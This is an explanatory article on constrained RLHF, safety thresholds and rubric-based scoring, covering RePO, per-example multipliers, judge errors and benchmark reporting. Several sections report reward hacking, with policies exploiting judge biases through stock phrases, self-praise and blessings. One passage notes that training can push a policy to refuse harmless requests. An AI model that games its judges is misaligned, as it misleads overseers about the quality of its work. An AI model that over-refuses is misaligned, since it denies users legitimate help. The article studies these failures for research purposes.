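A policy can meet a limit on its average while many of its responses fail, as in the two-prompt example from Peng and colleagues. In their experiments with Safe RLHF, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model ended with an average cost of −6.92, well below zero, but about 23 per cent of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model.

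Tightening the limit may not help much, because the policy can lower its average by making safe responses even safer. Peng and colleagues started one run from a model that already met the limit but was often unsafe, and training with the average constraint did not make it safer. This is expected, because the update rule lowers the multiplier whenever the average is below the limit.

A test by another group fits this explanation. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied Safe RLHF to Mistral-7B. The model's average helpfulness score rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but its share of harmless responses barely changed, from 69.24 to 68.35 per cent. The starting model's average harmlessness score was already positive, so it probably met the limit from the beginning. The constraint was still useful, because training on helpfulness alone reduced the harmless share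 to 38.88 per cent.

Peng and colleagues call their remedy, which replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO). In practice it divides each batch in two. Safe responses train the policy on helpfulness alone. For unsafe responses, the training signal combines reward and cost in the proportions

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\big(R - \lambda C\big)$$

The weight follows a different rule as well:

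$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda + \alpha\, \overline{\max(C,0)},\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

where the bar denotes the batch average. The rectified average is never negative, so this weight never falls. It rises after every batch that contains an unsafe response, until it reaches a cap. Peng and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ is therefore not an ordinary multiplier. The usual theory assumes that some policy can do strictly better than every limit, and no policy can have a rectified average below zero.

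They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The last two columns give the percentage of safe responses, first according to the cost model and then according to GPT-4, which judged a partly different set of prompts:

| Model | Training method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
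| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

For Alpaca-7B, the two methods reached similar average costs, but Safe RLHF left more than twice as many responses that the cost model rated unsafe. RePO also slightly raised the helpfulness score of both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it. This makes sense if Safe RLHF was making already safe answers more cautious, which RePO doesn't reward.

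GPT-4's verdicts are a better test than the cost model's, because both training methods relied on that kind of cost model. GPT-4's verdicts support the same ranking but suggest that the responses are much less safe. GPT-4 judged 28 to 31 per cent of responses unsafe even from models trained with a penalty for every detected violation.

RePO also lets helpfulness compensate for a lack of safety. An unsafe response can still score higher than a safe one if it is helpful enough and the weight on safety is low, though the weight keeps rising while such responses persist. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead uses a fixed penalty, which removes the instability caused by the policy and the weight adjusting to each other, but the developer again has to choose the size of the penalty.

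### A separate multiplier for every example

RePO uses one weight for all unsafe responses, although some prompts are much harder to handle safely than others. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own multiplier. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from fixed examples instead of its own new responses. Training can therefore return to the same example and adjust its multiplier.

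Let $\ell_i$ be the loss that measures how badly the model handles example $i$, $\epsilon$ the highest loss allowed, and $\lambda_i$ the example's multiplier. The weight on that loss in the model's next update is

$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + 2\alpha(\ell_i - \epsilon)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term reflects a history of violations on that example, and the second reacts immediately to the size of the current one. An example that the model handles with plenty of room to spare gets no weight.

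In the safety experiment, the model had to give refusals a high probability on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts, while staying close to a helpful reference model. Hounie and colleagues also tested tool calling and passage ranking. They measured the average constraint value in the worst 5 per cent of test examples, on a different scale for each task:

| Task | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Constraint on each example |
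|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Tool calling | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Passage ranking | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

In the ranking task, raising the fixed penalty and tightening the average constraint both reduced moderate violations or the average, but hardly changed the largest violations. This is the clearest evidence that a stricter constraint on the average isn't a substitute for a requirement on each example.

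The individual constraints could preserve more helpfulness than an average constraint. With them, the model refused every held-out harmful prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 per cent. An average constraint strict enough to give the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9 per cent. A single multiplier has to be large enough for the hardest prompts, which makes it unnecessarily large for the easy ones. In tool calling, however, the average constraint did slightly better on the main objective, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

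Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, and their multipliers could then grow until they distorted everything else the model learned. Hounie and colleagues therefore let training relax individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. This reduces the influence of bad examples but also makes the model less safe. On another set of test prompts, the share of responses that a classifier judged harmless fell from 96 per cent with strict limits to 77 per cent with a high penalty on relaxation and 60 per cent with a lower one. The models trained with relaxed limits stayed closer to their helpful reference.

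## Where should a threshold be set when the scores are unreliable?

A small error in a score can move a response across a threshold, so the right level depends on how often the judge is wrong. Strict rules are the most sensitive to these errors, because one wrong verdict can cancel the whole reward. But thresholds can also help when scores are unreliable, because once a policy reaches the required level, training can stop pushing it towards higher scores that may no longer mean better answers.

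### A judge that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose a response meets all ten criteria in a rubric, and the judge assesses each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The response's expected average score is 0.95. A rule that requires all ten criteria accepts it only if every verdict is right, which happens with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. If another response misses one criterion, the rule accepts it only if the judge is wrong about that criterion and right about the other nine, which happens with probability $0.05 \times 0.95^9$, or about 3 per cent.

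A developer might try to rescue the good responses by requiring fewer passes:

| Passes required | Accepted if all ten are met | Accepted if one is missed | Accepted if two are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 60% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 9 of 10 | 91% | 65% | 7% |
| 8 of 10 | 99% | 93% | 69% |

A rule that allows one failed verdict accepts most good responses, but it also accepts nearly two-thirds of responses with a real fault. It doesn't distinguish a real fault from a judging error, because both appear as nine passes out of ten.

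The strict rule still makes fewer wrong comparisons than an average does. When training compares a response that meets all ten criteria with one that misses one, the average ranks them correctly 70 per cent of the time, ranks them wrongly 7 per cent of the time, and ties them the other 23 per cent. The strict rule ranks them correctly 58 per cent of the time and wrongly only 1 per cent, but it ties them the other 41 per cent, and a tie gives no information about which response is better.

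*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that adding criteria to a weighted sum keeps reducing its errors if the criteria are uncorrelated and each one is informative. But adding criteria makes the strict rule more likely to reject good responses. With twenty criteria, it would accept a fully satisfactory response only 36 per cent of the time.

An accuracy of 95 per cent is close to the best measured in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 language models' verdicts with human labels on 2,458 criteria. Scores were averaged over accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The best judge scored 94.7 per cent on research reports, and the best on records of coding agents at work scored 89.4. At 89.4 per cent, a rule that requires a response to meet ten criteria would accept only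 a third of fully satisfactory responses. Accuracy also depended on the type of criterion. On the coding records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 per cent on planning and 72.1 on tool use, so a strict requirement might suit planning but not tool use.

Random errors like these mostly slow learning, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. If $\rho^-$ is the share of good responses that a checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of bad ones that it accepts, the training signal shrinks by the factor

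$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

For the strict rule and responses that miss one criterion, $J$ is about $1 - 0.03 - 0.40 = 0.57$. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and a model reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, against 75.9 with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when they flipped 30 per cent. In a coding experiment with $J$ fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad ones. The coding result is modest evidence for setting a threshold too high rather than too low, provided the errors are random.

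### When errors occur together

A judge's errors on different criteria are often correlated. Suppose a judge passes every criterion for 5 per cent of responses, fails every criterion for another 5 per cent and is right about the rest. Each verdict is still correct 95 per cent of the time. Compared with independent errors, the strict rule accepts 95 per cent of fully satisfactory responses instead of 60, and 5 per cent of those that miss one criterion instead of 3. It also accepts 5 per cent of responses that miss all ten, instead of about one in ten trillion.

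Correlation therefore makes a strict rule fairer to good responses but much easier to fool. In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn what makes the judge pass everything. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94 per cent of outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept as a correct answer. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" cut the share of correct answers from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

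Asking the same judge again doesn't help much. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a judge assess each of ten solutions ten times, and its verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3 per cent of the time. A majority vote among the verdicts of a judge this consistent would leave most of its errors uncorrected.

Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. With three independent judges, each right 95 per cent of the time, a majority vote would raise the strict rule's acceptance of good responses from 60 to 93 per cent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found much less independence. It compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, with three language models on nine sets of human-labelled judgements. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0 per cent of the language models' verdicts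 matched its answer, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is in the right place, and developers need some human labels to check the threshold.

### Stopping before higher scores mean worse text

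Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the effects of optimizing too much for an imperfect score. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its labels. Past some point, raising a proxy's score can lower the gold-standard score.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used that point as a threshold. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two scores. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They evaluated the model by averaging several other measures of the text's quality and diversity.

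They first trained models on each score alone, without a penalty for drifting from the original model. As the training score rose, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the training score at which the evaluation score peaked the proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the evaluation results as a function of both scores, because the two are correlated. The highest point on that surface differed from the two separate peaks and gave better thresholds. A threshold that is right for one objective alone can therefore be wrong when training raises another objective too.

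Their best method then kept the model as close as possible to the original while holding both scores at their proxy points. Its multipliers could become negative, so training could push a score back down if it rose above its proxy point. A variant that required each score only to reach its proxy point did nearly as well, but its intent score kept rising past that point. Both methods beat a tuned weighted sum. When training lasted three times as long, the method that held the scores in place was also more stable than the weighted sum.

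The results depended on the exact thresholds. With thresholds 10 per cent lower, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. With thresholds 10 per cent higher, training put too little weight on staying close to the original model and pushed the scores past the point where they were useful. Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusted the thresholds during a single run. It worked well, but the range of workable thresholds was small, so the search may have started near a good answer. All their methods need some access to the quality that developers really care about, which here was another automatic score for a small model.

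A gate doesn't relieve this pressure if a weighted sum still ranks the responses that pass. The pressure disappears only if the score counts as a pass or a fail, the reward stops rising at the threshold, or a multiplier falls to zero.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same procedure to a reward model based on a language model, using a gold-standard model to locate the peak. *IR³* (2026) tries to separate the part of a reward that comes from exploiting its flaws, and one of the paper's methods caps only that part.

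Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested ceilings on the reward. A lower fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking, but a gradual limit worked best in their main comparison. For the gradual limit, they subtracted a reference response's score from each response's score and applied the sigmoid function to the difference, so the reward rose quickly at first and then levelled off. After one pass through the data with PPO, a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 70.8 per cent of the time, after adjusting for length. The figure was 0.1 per cent with the raw reward. Clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running average also failed completely, probably because the limits rose along with the scores. The gradual limit helped less with GRPO than with PPO.

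*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a hard ceiling on the reward reduced hacking but treated excellent responses the same as acceptable ones, and sometimes gave worse results than no ceiling.

Researchers also disagree about when to stop training. Fu and colleagues found that quality was still high when their limited reward levelled off, so they recommend stopping there. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that quality may start to fall before the score stops rising, and recommends keeping a separate source of evidence about quality. The second approach is safer, since a plateau can't reveal a fault that the reward doesn't measure.

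### Ways of choosing the level

One way to choose a threshold is to label a sample of responses and see what share is acceptable at each score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this for a harmlessness score that runs from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of responses scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so the paper suggests a threshold of −12. Human labels would be better, because GPT-4 may share the reward model's mistakes.

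The 90 per cent figure also covers everything from −12 to 0. If harmlessness rises with the score, responses just above −12 are less safe than that average, and a policy that only just meets the threshold will give those responses. A developer should therefore check what share of responses near the threshold are acceptable, rather than the average for all responses above it.

Developers also need to repeat the calibration as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one.

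A threshold can also be based on what an existing model achieves. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) measures the average helpfulness of a reference policy and of a greedy policy, and requires the new policy to close 70 per cent of the gap. If the two averages were 1.0 and 3.0, the threshold would be 2.4. This helps avoid thresholds that are impossible to meet, but the threshold is only as meaningful as the helpfulness score. A reference model that is often unsafe is also a poor standard for safety.

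A developer can instead decide what failure rate is tolerable, such as 1 per cent. This is the easiest level to explain, but the judge's errors change what it means. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe responses and misses 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If the true failure rate is $q$, the measured rate is

$$0.05 + 0.90\,q$$

Even a perfect policy would appear to fail 5 per cent of the time, so it could never meet a measured limit of 1 per cent. To allow a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the developer would have to set the measured limit at 5.9 per cent.

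This correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated error rate. If the judge wrongly flags 4 per cent of safe responses instead of 5, a measured rate of 5.9 per cent corresponds to a true rate of about 2.1 per cent. If it wrongly flags 6 per cent, no policy can meet the limit. When failures are rare, a small mistake in estimating the judge's errors can be larger than the failure rate, and improving the judge helps more than choosing the threshold more carefully.

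### Signs of a bad level

If the policy can't reach a threshold, the threshold's multiplier grows without bound. In the earlier example of the multiplier's update, the step size was 10 and the limit was 1 per cent. If judging errors keep the measured failure rate at 5 per cent or more, the multiplier rises by at least 0.4 at every step. Starting from 1, it would reach at least 41 after 100 steps. Avoiding flags, including mistaken ones, would then outweigh almost everything else in training, and the policy might learn to refuse harmless requests. Some methods cap the multiplier, as Moskovitz and colleagues did. A multiplier that stays at its cap is then a sign that the policy may be unable to reach the threshold.

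A policy may also be unable to meet several thresholds together even if it could meet each one alone. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) points out that general constraints can favor opposing decisions, which makes it harder to prove that multipliers stay bounded. It also shows that satisfying one constraint by a wide margin can offset violating another in the combined objective. A developer should therefore plot each constraint separately.

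If a threshold is too low, its multiplier falls to zero and stays there, so the constraint has no effect on training. A multiplier of zero isn't always a mistake, however, because the constraint can still prevent a later decline.

The third problem is that a policy can settle just above the threshold, because a pass-or-fail reward gives nothing extra for a higher score. In the experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues, average scores did settle near their targets when the method held them there. If measurement errors are symmetric and the true scores are spread evenly around the threshold, about half the responses measured exactly at it are really below it. A safety margin can correct for this. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, requiring a measured score about 0.08 above the true target leaves a 5 per cent chance that a response measured at the new threshold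 is really below the target. The margin protects against random errors but not against a bias that the policy learns to exploit.

### Judges with a bias that training can find

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL to study such biases. Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe the true quality of a response directly. CHERRL therefore adds a known bias to an ordinary judge's score:

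$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the biased score and tracked the clean score separately.

The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. The biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. This began at step 68 for blessings in medical answers, but only at step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task. The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the feature it rewarded appeared more often in good responses early in training. On HealthBench, training with the clean score raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a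 bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues didn't test thresholds, but their formula shows how a bias would affect one. With a threshold of 0.8, self-praise could lift a response with a clean score of 0.3 to a pass. A response with a clean score of 0.8 would pass anyway, so if the reward were only a pass or a fail, the incentive for self-praise would remain only for responses that would otherwise fail. An exploit can also begin after the threshold is set. A developer who calibrated the threshold at step 100 of the self-praise run would have seen no sign of the exploit, which began at step 478.

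Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead make the target less predictable. At each training step, they remove a random share of a rubric's criteria from the weighted sum and score every response to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

The training judge and a stronger judge both scored responses on benchmarks not used in training. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72 per cent. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science. In the medical experiments, dropout rates of 30 to 50 per cent worked well, and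 60 per cent did slightly worse than no dropout. Dropout barely changed peak scores and mainly reduced the decline afterwards, so a developer who could identify the peak and stop training there would gain little from it.

The training judge's errors were almost all lenient. It rarely failed a criterion that the stronger judge passed, but in the medical run without dropout, about 40 per cent of all criteria were passed by the training judge and failed by the stronger one. Mahmoud and colleagues had found similar leniency. With such a judge, a strict rule errs mostly by accepting bad responses, not by rejecting good ones as in the earlier arithmetic. Lowering the threshold to compensate for judging errors would let through more bad responses.

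Random dropping would also weaken an all-must-pass rule much more than it weakens a sum. If the rule applied a random five of ten criteria, a response with one fault would not be checked for that fault half the time. With the 95 per cent judge and independent errors, the rule would accept that response about 41 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent, and would accept a faultless response 77 per cent of the time. It therefore seems better to apply essential requirements at every step and drop only criteria that contribute to a sum. Yang and colleagues tested dropout only with sums.

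Near-duplicate criteria need to be dropped together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, both disappear only 25 per cent of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes the requirement half the time, and this improved the stronger judge's scores further. In a strict gate, duplicates also give the judge more chances to reject a good response without adding a new requirement.

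### A level is also a value judgement

Setting a threshold means deciding how much harm is acceptable, rather than how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the better approach for requirements that aren't negotiable. Others can check and dispute a stated threshold, and relaxing it is a visible change. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Ramirez et al. accept that penalties may suit preferences that developers are willing to trade off.

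This is a good argument for publishing thresholds, but it doesn't make them objective. A limit of 1 per cent treats a failure rate of 0.9 per cent as acceptable and gives no credit for reducing it further, and developers can't determine by measurement whether that is right. They can also tune a threshold in the same way as a weight. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* tried several cost limits and used 1.495 because it gave a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, which still meant deciding how much of one to give up for the other.

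## How does the choice change what an evaluation reports?

An evaluation that ranks models also has to combine their scores, and the rule it uses can decide which model comes first. The mathematics results of Yuan and colleagues show this clearly. They averaged each model's accuracy, format and length scores over three test sets, then averaged those three figures into an overall score. Besides fixed equal weights and their own adaptive weights, they tested two versions of an earlier adaptive method, DRBO. The "inverse" version raises the weight of low-scoring objectives, and the "delta" version raises the weight of objectives that have recently improved most. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, out of 100:

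| Training rule | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 | 25.58 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 | 37.53 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 | 43.52 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 | 51.15 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 | 60.72 |

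DRBO delta ranks first by average score, and adaptive weights rank fourth. Fixed weights average 29 points more than the untrained model, although training with them cut its accuracy by a third. Ranking by lowest score instead puts adaptive weights first and fixed weights fourth. The untrained model is last under both rules because it rarely writes the required markers, although a missing marker matters much less to most users than a wrong answer.

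The winner depends on the accuracy threshold. If a model must be at least as accurate as the untrained one, only the model with adaptive weights passes. If the threshold is 50, DRBO delta also passes, and it wins if the passing models are then ranked by their average. At 65, every model fails.

Changing the weights in the average could also reverse the result. Adaptive weights score higher than DRBO delta if accuracy gets more than about 73 per cent of the weight and format and length split the rest equally. A developer who mainly wants correct answers might find that weighting reasonable, but someone who sees only the published average can't recalculate it.

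The average misleads most on AIME, the hardest test. After training with fixed weights, a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, solved none of the problems but scored 97 on both format and length, for an average of 65. The untrained Qwen3-4B solved 26 per cent of the same problems but averaged 20.

Even the full table doesn't show how many responses were both correct and properly formatted. On the AMC problems, 63.6 per cent of the responses from the model with adaptive weights were correct and 74.7 per cent were properly formatted, so between 38.3 and 63.6 per cent were both. Over all three test sets, the range is 39 to 61 per cent for adaptive weights and 47 to 51 per cent for DRBO delta. Either model could have the higher share, and only the scores of individual responses would show which one does.

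### A driving score with gates and an average

Some evaluations use both approaches. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced the driving benchmark that Girgis and colleagues later used to test constraints. A planner sees a real traffic scene and commits to a route for the next four seconds, and a simulation calculates five scores between 0 and 1. The original version combines them as

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

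NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, and C measures comfort. TTC is 1 if the car always stays at least a minimum time away from a collision, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a route earns 0.9 for progress and 1 for time to collision, but 0 for comfort because the car brakes too sharply. Its score is 0.79. If the car also hits a pedestrian, NC is 0 and so is the score for the scene. Hitting a static object instead would set NC to 0.5 and the score to 0.40. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that only the added terms allow a compromise, for example between comfort and progress.

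Deciding which terms to multiply is therefore a decision about what a planner may trade away. TTC is an added term, so a planner that passes dangerously close to another car can still score 0.58 if its progress and comfort are perfect. The second version of the benchmark moved some of these boundaries. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), its formula is

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \text{DDC} \cdot \text{TLC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

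The new gates are for driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). LK measures lane keeping, and HC and EC both measure comfort. The first version also calculated DDC but gave it a weight of zero.

NAVSIM averages scores across scenes, so its gates prevent compensation only within a scene. A planner that drives perfectly in 95 of 100 scenes and hits someone in the other five gets 0.95, the same as a planner that never hits anyone and scores 0.95 in every scene. A reader who cares about collisions needs the collision rate as well as the combined score.

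### Three ways to report medical answers

HealthBench, the medical test used in several of the training experiments, combines criteria mainly by adding them. It has 48,562 distinct criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth points, which are negative for harmful content, and a response's score is the share of the available positive points it earns.

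Developers can also report the criteria in groups. *Health-SCORE* (2026) gives separate scores for five qualities, before and after its own method improved the answers:

| Quality | Off-the-shelf system | With Health-SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Context awareness | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Following instructions | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Completeness | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Communication | 0.54 | 0.65 |

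The plain average of the five qualities rises from 0.54 to 0.64. More than half of that gain comes from context awareness, which was by far the weakest quality, but a reader who saw only the average could mistake it for a moderate improvement in all five. A second judge gave scores within about 0.01 of these, so the unevenness doesn't depend on which of the two judges is used.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the loss of appropriateness by scoring HealthBench's consensus criteria separately.

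Neither score shows how much a model's answers to the same question vary. To measure this, an evaluator can sample several answers to each conversation and keep only the lowest score. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average performance. The lowest of sixteen scores will usually be worse than the lowest of four, so a worst-case score is hard to interpret without the number of samples.

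### Average scores and complete successes

Other benchmarks count a task as a success only if the response meets every criterion. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released one called Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. In Harvey's first report on the results, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) call this the "all-pass standard". Vals AI publishes both this figure and the average share of criteria met:

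| Model | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

Judging by the average, all four models appear to have nearly mastered legal work, but the strict figure for the same answers suggests that even the best model fails almost three tasks in four. The models' strict figures also span 10.8 points, compared with 1.7 for the averages, and they put Qwen 4 Max and Muse Ember in the opposite order.

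*Parthenon Law* (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 1,251 tasks in the benchmark. The agent met 90.2 per cent of the criteria but completed only 12 per cent of the tasks. The gap is large because each task has so many criteria, ranging from 23 to 194 with a median of 57.

That is still more than we would expect if its mistakes were spread evenly. If the agent had an independent 90.2 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete about 0.3 per cent of tasks with 57 criteria and 9 per cent of the shortest tasks. Its mistakes must therefore cluster in some tasks and leave others free of errors. This matters to a law firm deciding how much of the work a lawyer has to check, but the firm can't learn it from an average.

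Counting only complete successes also avoids giving credit for doing nothing. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests whether models can answer professionals' questions about spreadsheets. Many of its criteria forbid a specific error or apply only if the response mentions a certain item. An empty response would meet 263 of the 791 criteria, or 33 per cent, but wouldn't pass any task. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly listed three of the eight codes that a user needed. It met four of the seven criteria, but the user would have been missing most of the answer.

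A high average can also hide a mistake that makes the work unusable. One task in *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) is to decide whether an investment fund's reports are ready to send to a client. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. A response could find the error but recommend sending the reports once someone confirms the unit of the price, without waiting for a correction. That response could fail only one of the 20 criteria and score 95 per cent, although the client would receive false accounts.

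### What all-or-nothing reporting loses

A rule that requires every criterion to be met gives a response that meets 56 of 57 criteria the same score as one that meets none. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, agents passed 52 to 66 per cent of the test cases on tasks they failed. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ranks models by the average share of criteria they meet, because partial credit separates models that complete most of a task from those that fail outright. It also reports how often a model completes a task in all eight attempts.

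Strict scores are especially uninformative about weak models. In DAYJOB's healthcare tasks, 10 of 30 models never met all the criteria in a single attempt. They all score zero, and a developer whose model improved from meeting 20 per cent of the criteria to meeting 80 might see no change. In *iOSWorld* (2026), the strongest model tested on phone tasks met 81 per cent of the criteria on average, which a pass rate alone would not show.

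Strict scores are also less certain, because each task contributes only a pass or a fail. In GDP.xlsx, Gemini 4 Argon completed 38.3 per cent of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 30.3 per cent. With only 70 tasks, the standard error on Gemini's score is up to 5.8 points, so a different selection of tasks could plausibly have changed the order.

Judging errors add to the uncertainty, because one wrong verdict can fail a faultless response. Lenient judges pass responses that should fail. One judge tested in *iOSWorld* gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human annotators, and it wrongly passed more than twice as many criteria.

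With a perfect judge, splitting a rubric criterion into parts affects a response's average score but not whether it passes the strict test, which requires meeting every criterion. Suppose a response meets three of four criteria, and satisfies two of the three parts of the fourth. It scores 75 per cent with the original rubric and 83 per cent if the three parts become separate criteria, but it fails the strict test in both cases.

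In practice, splitting criteria also changes strict results, because the judge has more verdicts to get wrong and is less likely to overlook a missing part. Rubric writers also tend to add minor requirements when they write in more detail, and each one can only lower the strict pass rate. LawNext describes a legal task with nine planted issues and 57 criteria. The strict rule would fail a memo that covers all nine issues but misses one small detail, even though a lawyer might accept it.

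### Rules between the two extremes

One compromise is to allow a few misses. These are the percentages of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model in DAYJOB, that pass under three rules:

| Requirement | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Every criterion | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| All but one criterion | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| At least 90 per cent of criteria | 62.4 | 58.3 |

The model appears to fail three-quarters of its healthcare work under the first rule but complete more than half of it under the last. Rankings changed much less, and Opus 5.5 came first at every level Finley and colleagues tested. The choice of level therefore matters more for deciding whether to rely on the model than for deciding which model to buy. But a rule that allows any criterion to fail would also accept the response about the fund's accounts.

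*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, avoids that problem by labelling each criterion's importance. An attempt must pass every criterion labelled "crux" or "critical", while major, minor and extra-credit criteria never block a pass. This resembles a training gate on essential criteria, and it depends on accurate labels. If the author labels a decisive criterion "major", an attempt can fail that criterion and still pass.

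*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a weighted average with a minimum score for each part of a task. It has 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. A judge scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, and a task passes if its weighted average is at least 85 per cent and no part scores below 3.

The floor had very little effect. Across 1,463 attempts by 19 agents, removing it would have raised the pass rate from 31.72 to 32.06 per cent, a difference of five attempts. This is partly because, when a task has few parts, requiring a high average leaves little room for strong parts to make up for a weak one. With four equally weighted parts, a response that scores 2 on one of them can reach 85 per cent only if the other three are perfect. In a rubric with 57 equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, the same average would allow eight complete failures.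 A floor or a list of essential criteria therefore matters much more in long rubrics.

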